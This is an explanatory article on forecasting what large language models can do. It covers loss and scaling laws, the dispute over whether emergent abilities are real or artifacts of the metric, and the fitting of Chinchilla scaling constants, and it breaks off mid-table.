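# Predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and whether to build them in steps or in one leap

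## What is being predicted, and the ways an AI system can be built

Capability forecasting means predicting what an AI system will be able to do before anyone has built it or tested it thoroughly. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and software agents that write code or operate a computer for a user. A developer commits hundreds of millions of dollars to a leading system before seeing it work, and has to decide beforehand what to test for and which safeguards to have ready. Forecasting is hard because a language model acquires its abilities through training, without anyone programming them in, and people discover them afterwards.

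### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, start at random values. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining, the first and most general stage, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely, repeating this over an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The trained model has facts such as "apples grow on trees" (an example from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University) even though no programmer entered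 them.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may reflect people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result. Developers have used such training to make models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Most improvement used to come from larger pretraining runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used.

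Finally, developers put the model inside other software. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Forecasters have to specify whether they mean the model or the system, because a model with a browser and a code editor can do things that the model alone cannot.

Forecasters work mainly with three quantities. One is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of about 3 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The largest training runs of 2025 likely passed 10^26, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

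Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first token that actually occurred, p₂ to the second and so on through N tokens, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called "log-perplexity". The perplexity in this example is 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

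The third quantity, the task score, is performance on a particular test, usually the share of questions answered correctly. A score means little unless it is compared with the result of guessing, which is 25% on a four-option test. It is also only a sample of the underlying capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists several ways a score can misrepresent that capability: the test questions may have leaked into the training data, the answer key may contain mistakes, and merely changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift results a good deal. A low score is even harder to interpret, because someone may later find a better prompt. A capability therefore means what a system can do when people have prompted, equipped and tested it well enough to reveal it.

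### Loss, known tests and unlisted abilities

Someone who asks how good the next model will be may want to know its average loss, its score on an existing test, or whether it will have abilities and behaviours that nobody has thought to list. Some of these are much easier to predict than others. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, is the early and still standard statement of this difference. It argued that large models combine a highly predictable loss with specific abilities that nobody can reliably predict.

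Ganguli and colleagues make a strong case that loss is predictable. When developers increase model size, data and compute together, loss falls along a smooth curve that holds over several orders of magnitude, with only tiny deviations. They compare the three to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where too little of any one limits the result. Lower loss goes with better performance on many tasks, on average, so a company can estimate fairly well how much general improvement its money will buy. That makes a large training run easier to justify than most speculative research.

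Scores on known tests were less predictable. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Results were similar for DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, barely above guessing, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Researchers still dispute how much of such a jump comes from the way they score the test.

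A model's average loss can fall smoothly while its score on a particular task jumps. Ganguli and colleagues illustrate why by comparing it to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season. Suppose that one token in a million in the test text is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 80%. The loss on each of them falls by ln 80, or about 4.4, but the average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.0000044. A model can therefore go from failing at addition to being competent at it with no visible change in its loss curve.

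Abilities that nobody has listed are a different problem, because there is no curve to extend. Ganguli and colleagues showed this by having their models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the models were not built for and, they stressed, should not be used for. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants from a Florida county and compared the answers with those of COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the descriptions included race, that model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones; the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The experiment shows that a finished model can have an ability that nobody notices until someone tries the right input, although 63% accuracy is poor and the result is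 not evidence of a dangerous skill.

This division has largely held through four years of larger models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the losses of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1, and Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which point. He expects more transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.7, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says developers may not be testing for them today. Loss also doesn't capture much of what post-training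 adds. For example, training a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without changing its perplexity.

### What "emergent" means

Writers on this subject call surprising abilities "emergent", but they mean several different things by the word. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the term to George Henry Lewes in 1877 and credit its wide use to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that large aggregates of particles have properties that can't be worked out from those of a few particles.

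In the broadest sense of the term, an emergent ability is one that nobody designed. As CSET observes, this covers everything a neural network can do, so the label does not distinguish one ability from another.

Wei and colleagues proposed a narrower definition, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models, and they described a typical pattern in which scores stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise sharply. They thus presented "absent in small models", "sudden" and "unpredictable" together, and many later writers have treated them as one property.

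Whether a capability is new, whether it appeared suddenly and whether it could have been predicted are separate questions. In CSET's example, a professional basketball player has skills that the same person lacked at five, but those skills came from years of small improvements. Sudden changes can also be predictable. Water, for example, boils abruptly but at a known temperature. In language models, Ganguli and colleagues found that the toxicity of generated text, meaning how rude or disrespectful it was, rose smoothly as models grew. No one had designed that behaviour, but it increased gradually enough that a developer could have predicted the trend from a few small models.

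How suddenly an ability seems to appear depends partly on which model sizes exist. GPT-3's accuracy on addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, but OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between those sizes, so the published results don't show whether the rise was steep or steady. The size needed for an ability also varies between models. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to score well above chance on MMLU, while Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, did so with 70 billion and a similar amount of compute.

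Some complexity scientists would drop most of this vocabulary. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reserve "emergence" for cases where a system reorganises so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict it. Their model case is fluid dynamics, which uses bulk quantities such as pressure to predict how a liquid flows, without tracking individual molecules. Meeting this standard requires evidence about the inside of the network, but not a sudden jump in ability. Berti and colleagues, who adopt the stricter standard, note that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue. It is a better scientific concept, but awkward for forecasters, who must make predictions before the network exists. For forecasting, it is more practical to call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger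 ones have it, and to require separate evidence for whether it appears suddenly and whether it can be predicted.

### Step size and structure

How much a new system can surprise its makers depends partly on two choices about how they build it, step size and structure. Step size is how far the new system exceeds the last one that somebody tested, whether in compute, loss or measured capability. Structure is what the system consists of. A layered system is an assembly of parts that people build and test separately, each resting on parts that already work. A monolithic system is one model, trained as a whole, whose internal parts nobody designed. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) describes the field's move from layered systems, which engineers built by stacking blocks, to monolithic ones, which they train and then search for useful behaviour.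 People confuse step size with structure, probably because "building step by step" can suggest both small increments and separate components, but layered and monolithic systems have each been built in both small and large steps.

Robotics has a clear example of a layered system built in small steps. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) began with a complete control system that only avoided contact with objects, so he had a working machine to test from the first layer onwards. He debugged this layer thoroughly and never altered it afterwards. He then added a layer that made the robot wander, and planned further layers for exploring, building maps and eventually reasoning about objects. A higher layer could read data from the layer below and override that layer, but the lower layer kept running, so the robot would still not hit a wall if the upper layer failed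 to respond in time.

The usual robot of that period was also layered, and engineers had to build it in one leap. They divided the problem into sensing, mapping, planning, execution and motor control, with each stage feeding the next. They could work on the stages separately, but, as Brooks pointed out, the robot could not run until they had built some version of every stage, so they could test the whole robot only at the end.

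PaLM, a Google language model, is an example of a monolithic system built in one leap. Wei and colleagues compare its 62-billion-parameter version with the 540-billion-parameter one, which took roughly ten times the compute. The larger version did significantly better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had failed that test when given one worked example, and its developers had suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the reason. PaLM succeeded without the redesign they proposed. The tenfold increase in compute was enough, but because there was no model between the two sizes, nobody could tell how much of the increase was necessary.

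A monolithic system can also advance in small steps, although whether a step counts as small depends on the measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. He notes one exception between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the larger GPT-4.5. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may distort the comparison somewhat. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, post-training turned chatbots into reasoning models, so comparing the two by loss alone would have shown almost no change even though their capabilities differed a great deal.

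## Checking whether an apparent jump in ability is real

The choice of measure affects how large the step between two models looks and whether an ability seems to arrive all at once. Anyone who sees a sudden jump on a graph should check whether the measurement produced it before drawing conclusions about the model. The check has four steps, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. Plotting scores against scale needs only published results. Changing the metric needs the models' saved answers, and adding test questions or attempts means running the models again. Replotting the scores against loss is usually hardest for an outsider, because developers often don't publish the loss.

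### Plotting scores against scale

Many of the best-known jumps come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that 450 researchers put together. *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, a Quanta Magazine article reprinted in Nautilus, reports that larger models did steadily better on most of the tasks, but on others scores stayed near zero for a while and then leapt. The benchmark's creators called this "breakthrough" behaviour. Their examples, according to Berti and colleagues, included detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic. They also noticed that the leaps disappeared under metrics that gave partial credit, which was an early reason to doubt the metric.

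Wei and colleagues turned such observations into a catalogue. They plotted each score against training compute, with one point per model. The models are now of historical interest, but later arguments keep returning to these thresholds:

| Task | Model family | Parameters at which scores rose above chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
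| BIG-bench arithmetic | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | about 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Linking concepts such as compass directions to a grid drawn in text | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, which tests truthful answering | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Same word, same meaning? | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

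Two of the researchers also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Their lists contain 58 tasks with smooth improvement, 25 on which scores jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA, 42 on which they jumped only with PaLM, and 45 on which no model beat chance. The remaining 40 were too noisy or fitted none of these descriptions. Researchers can classify the same task differently. BIG-bench's creators considered identifying chemical elements a breakthrough task, but Wei and colleagues list it as smooth. The lists are also of little use for predicting which tasks will jump next. Arithmetic is the textbook example of a jump, yet a relatively low share of arithmetic tasks jumped, while the shares for analogies and emotional understanding were among the highest.

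As with GPT-3's addition scores, the strength of the evidence for a jump depends heavily on how many models were tested near the rise. Gopher's two largest versions had 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 43-fold difference in compute, so their TruthfulQA scores can't show whether ability rose suddenly or gradually between those sizes. LaMDA gives much better evidence because it came in 13 sizes between 2 million and 137 billion parameters.

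Thresholds also differ between families of models, as they did for Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size had not. Wei and colleagues suggest the reason may be PaLM's better training data or the way it splits numbers into single digits. A forecaster who had assumed those tasks required about 175 billion parameters would have been wrong within a couple of years.

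### Changing the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Their derivation starts from a smooth loss curve. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls with the number of parameters N as a power law,

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

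Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the right token is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which climbs gradually towards 1. Now suppose that a test counts an answer only if all L of its tokens are right, and that the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others. Then

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L.

A metric that counts wrong tokens instead gives about L × (1 − p(N)), which changes in proportion to p. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the two metrics compare as follows:

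| Chance that each digit is right | Loss per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 77% |

Between the first row and the second, the model's loss falls by more than half, but its exact score rises only from near zero to 3%. Between the second row and the last, the exact score rises to 77%, with no abrupt change in the model's accuracy on individual digits.

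Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that treating errors on different tokens as independent is a simplification. The digits of a sum depend on one another through carrying, and a model that has learned the procedure will tend to get them all right together. If a model gets either every digit right or none, the exact score equals the per-digit accuracy p, so the metric doesn't make improvement look any sharper. The derivation is therefore most convincing for tasks where errors on different tokens are close to independent.

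Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring method could produce an apparent jump in ability. They used the four GPT-3 models then open to outside users, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Given two worked examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only exactly correct answers counted, performance jumped for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, and found steady improvement. Because the outputs were the same, the difference came from the scoring. But with only four models, and a 26-fold difference in size between the two largest, the experiment cannot establish that the underlying improvement was smooth at every size.

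Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong token. This is a fair objection to edit distance as a measure of usefulness, but it weakens the original point less, because a forecaster can still use a poor measure of usefulness to check whether small models are improving.

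Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether jumps across BIG-bench occurred with particular tasks and models or with particular metrics. They used an emergence score, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical gap between neighbouring model sizes. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In a separate set of hand-labelled cases, two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers rescored its answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth.

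How strong the 92% figure is as evidence depends on how many tasks use those two metrics as their main score. If most tasks do, most jumps will appear under those metrics whatever causes them. Berti and colleagues also think the cut-off for the emergence score, which they give as 100, was too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call that a jump.

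A metric alone can produce an apparent jump in ability. The most direct demonstration came from image models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then devised a metric that counted only images with an error below a fixed cut-off, and a sudden "ability" to rebuild images appeared. They also tested networks that classify handwritten characters, and got similar jumps by giving credit only when every character in a set was right. These results don't show that metrics cause every jump in language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allow that some may be real.

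Wei and colleagues had already rescored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit for resembling the target, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, and the jumps remained under all of them. Berti and colleagues count this as evidence of real discontinuity, but BLEU is a poor test of it because a metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. BLEU combines the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences so that if any share is zero, the whole score is zero. A perfect three-word answer can therefore score 0, because it contains no four-word sequences. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, BLEU and a version of ROUGE both dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

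Even a continuous metric may not make scores predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question tracked compute. When they used the log-probability of the right answer among all the tokens the model could produce, about 90% of questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they considered only the listed options and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, the share fell to 40%.

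The correlation drops because of the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. For example, a larger model might double the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% but raise that of a wrong option from 5% to 25%. It now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and using it did not restore the correlation.

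### Adding test questions or attempts

A test that is too short can also produce an apparent jump. On a test of 1,000 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1 in 1,000. A model whose true success rate is 1 in 10,000 has a 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, chance of getting no questions right. A larger model that succeeds ten times as often still has a 37% chance of scoring zero. Two more tenfold improvements bring the score to about 1% and then 10%. On a graph, this looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise, although the success rate grew tenfold each time.

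A score of zero therefore needs a margin of error like any other. If a model gets none of 1,000 questions right, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A tester needs about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1 time in 10,000. In the five-digit example, a model with that success rate gets each digit right about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for picking digits at random.

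Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, performed above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as their derivation predicts. Berti and colleagues object that this part of the paper plots accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look like another even step. Both descriptions of the curve are accurate, because the small models had traces of the ability and most of the change that a user would notice came at the last step.

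A tester who has only a few questions can have the model attempt each one many times. This gives a precise success rate for those questions, but not for the task as a whole. Researchers have also made repeated attempts into a forecasting method.

Short tests can also produce apparent jumps by chance. BIG-bench's logical-arguments task has only 32 questions. On a four-option test of that length, a model that guesses will usually score between 10% and 40%. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes nearly 90,000 possible combinations. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some of these would probably show a jump by chance. Before relying on a jump found by searching a large benchmark, a forecaster should therefore check that it reappears on new questions.

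### Replotting against loss

Model size is a rough guide to how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on more data can outperform a larger one. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots performance against pretraining loss instead of model size.

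Researchers trained more than 30 models with the same architecture on one mixture of English and Chinese text, divided into tokens the same way. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets. Models with equal loss had about equal scores, regardless of their size.

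On eight of the datasets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K's school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues found that below 2.2, scores on these four climbed gradually as the loss kept falling, rather than jumping suddenly.

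A threshold in loss would explain why Wei and colleagues saw thresholds in size. If the amount of training data stays fixed, loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets and α is now positive. If an ability requires a loss below some value η, then a model needs more than N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters to have it. With more or better data, a smaller model can reach the same loss.

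Du and colleagues also tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the threshold. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval using a continuous measure, the probability given to the right answer, and performance still began to improve at the same loss. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues' account would suggest, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement reflected no knowledge of the answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, while one that picks an option at random and gives it 100% averages 1.5. The second model could halve its score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning anything about the questions. The tested models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

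Du and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that some thresholds do not come from the metric, but that evidence covers less than their conclusion suggests. They applied the continuous metrics only to the two exams. The thresholds in mathematics still rest on exact answers to problems with several steps, where p^L alone would produce a flat start. The loss of 2.2 also applies only to their text and tokens, so nobody can compare it with the losses that OpenAI has published for its models on internal code. Even between comparable models, loss can fail to predict ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching perplexity but very different abilities.

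### Other evidence for thresholds

Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025) that avoids task scores. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models learned the facts. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but above that share learning rose sharply. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text, so exact scoring cannot explain them.

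There is also a theoretical argument for thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies problems such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?", where a model must follow a chain of D links. A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text in a series of layers. Under simplified assumptions about how information moves between positions in the text, Muşat proved that a model needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow the chain. Five links need at least three layers, so a two-layer model will fail under any metric. Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the "mirage" paper.

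This result refutes the idea that every threshold comes from scoring, but it explains little about large models. By the same formula, 20 layers are enough for a chain of more than a billion links. Muşat notes that the number needed in practice is probably higher than the bound, and the small transformers in the experiments needed more layers for later links. Nobody has shown that a shortage of layers caused any of the jumps in BIG-bench.

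According to Berti and colleagues, however, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is compatible with the evidence for sharp jumps, because if each family of models crosses a threshold at a different size, a curve through thousands of models from many families will be smooth even if every family jumps. Chance differences between training runs make jumps even harder to see, since two runs that differ only in their random seed can end on different sides of a threshold.

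### Exact answers and advance predictions

Some critics accept the mathematics of the "mirage" paper but still think its conclusion misses the point. Jason Wei, the lead author of the original catalogue, has argued that the early reports of emergence were sound because only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic, according to the Nautilus article. Someone who uses a model to add up invoices gains nothing from four correct digits out of five. Partial success is equally useless in a harmful task that works only if every step is right. A developer who tracks only the smooth metric could report steady progress while a model's exact success rate rises from 3% to 77%.

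A forecaster needs both metrics, because the continuous one shows whether small models are getting closer and the exact one shows when the ability becomes useful. Converting per-token accuracy p into an exact score for an answer of L tokens is harder than the formula p^L suggests, because small errors in p compound over the length of the answer. For an answer of 20 tokens, a forecast of 95% per token implies an exact score of 36%, while 98% implies 67%.

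Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, also objected in the same article that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves when they already had the largest GPT-3 model's results. To make a prediction, they would have had to fit the curve to the three smaller models and publish a score for the 175-billion-parameter one before testing it. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the right answers improved while its scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

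### Whether a real jump would be emergence

Krakauer and colleagues consider most of this dispute irrelevant because neither a sudden curve nor a smooth one could meet their stricter definition of emergence. They use double descent to show the danger of relying on curves. In this pattern, a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. Ordinary linear regression can produce the same pattern, so they do not count it as evidence of emergence, even though it looks like a dramatic change of state.

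They set a higher standard for language models than for physical systems. Molecules in a fluid are simple and alike, so large-scale order among them needs explaining. In a language model, training has adjusted every part individually to fit an enormous amount of human knowledge, so impressive behaviour may need no explanation beyond the model having learned it. They therefore require evidence from inside the network, such as a compact representation that the model uses to do the task.

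*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this kind. The researchers studied small public models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right next token, a continuous measure, stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two neighbouring saved copies, at a time that varied with the seed. The researchers then imposed the attention patterns from the copy after the jump on the copy before it. These patterns determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and imposing them recovered most of the missing performance. The jump therefore had an identifiable internal cause, at least on these tasks. However, it occurred over the course of training, and the result does not establish that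 a larger model would jump past a smaller one in the same way.

### What the check can and cannot establish

If a jump disappears when someone rescores the same answers with a different metric, the original metric made the change look sharp, at least for those models and that task. A jump that remains has another cause, which may be a wide gap between model sizes, a lucky training run or a change in the data. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) states a theorem that a pass-or-fail score can jump even if the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps. But a jump in a pass-or-fail score is not evidence that the underlying change was gradual.

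More tests can narrow down the causes of an apparent jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples, since a model may have improved at using the examples rather than at the task itself. It is harder to tell which jumps reflect a change inside the model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes this as an open question. According to the review, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

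The check also needs an existing test and trained models. It can reveal progress that a score of zero hides, but it cannot predict the model size at which the score will start to rise, and it cannot be used for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

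## Extrapolating from small training runs to a larger model

To predict how a planned model will do on an existing test, a developer can train a series of much smaller models and extend the trend. The usual method has two stages. The developer first fits a formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data, then fits a curve that predicts the task score from the loss. Applying the formula and then the curve to the planned model gives its predicted score. The first stage works well enough that companies plan training runs around it. The second works for only some tasks, and even then a small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted score.

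### Fitting loss to model size and data

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two penalties shrink. If a is 0.35, for example, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the first penalty.

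Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then used a program to find the constants that best matched the measured losses. They gave large misses less weight than ordinary squared error would, to keep a few odd runs from distorting the fit.

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, fitted the same formula to them and got different values. The table uses both sets of constants to extrapolate to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla is about four times the size of the largest model used in the fit.

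| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A/N^a | 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.085 | 482.0/N^0.3478 = 0.081 |
| B/D^b | 410.7/D^0.2849 = 0.142 | 2085.4/D^0.3658 = 0.075 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with 10 times the parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two predictions for Chinchilla are close, but the corrected constants attribute more of the loss to E and only about half as much to limited data, so the gap between the predictions widens as the model grows. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes about 100 times the compute, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.08. The original constants then predict a loss of 1.81. That is below the corrected value of E, so under the corrected constants a model of any size would have a higher loss.

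Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 15% at 1.4 trillion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The original team confirmed the second mistake.

The mistakes also affected the formula's main practical use, deciding how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla based on two other methods. The correction therefore doesn't change their main finding that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion.

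Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for b/(a + b), the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute. Later work did not support that precision. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a more exact recovery of the same data, which gave an interval more than forty times as wide, centred on about 0.50.

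### How far a loss forecast can reach

A formula can fit existing runs closely and still predict new ones badly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the standard formula to all of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget runs and got a good match, even for the largest. They then fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and predicted the rest, the largest of which used 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. These predictions were noticeably worse, and their accuracy fell further as the gap in compute grew. Forecasters should therefore check how well a formula predicts runs left out of the fit, since a close match to the runs included in it is weak evidence.

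Li and Maddison's alternative treats training as a simple optimisation problem with random noise, which lets it account for batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. It predicted losses better than the standard formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it. But the largest test run used about 6 × 10^19 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so the result does not yet show that the method works for leading models.

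Small runs are cheap, and researchers have disagreed about whether very small ones are any use. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that they are, if the experimenters tune them thoroughly. Before training starts, a developer has to choose values such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Lourie and colleagues estimated scaling laws from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. At each scale they tried different numbers of settings, where one setting is a complete combination of these values, and kept the best results:

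| Settings tried per scale | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
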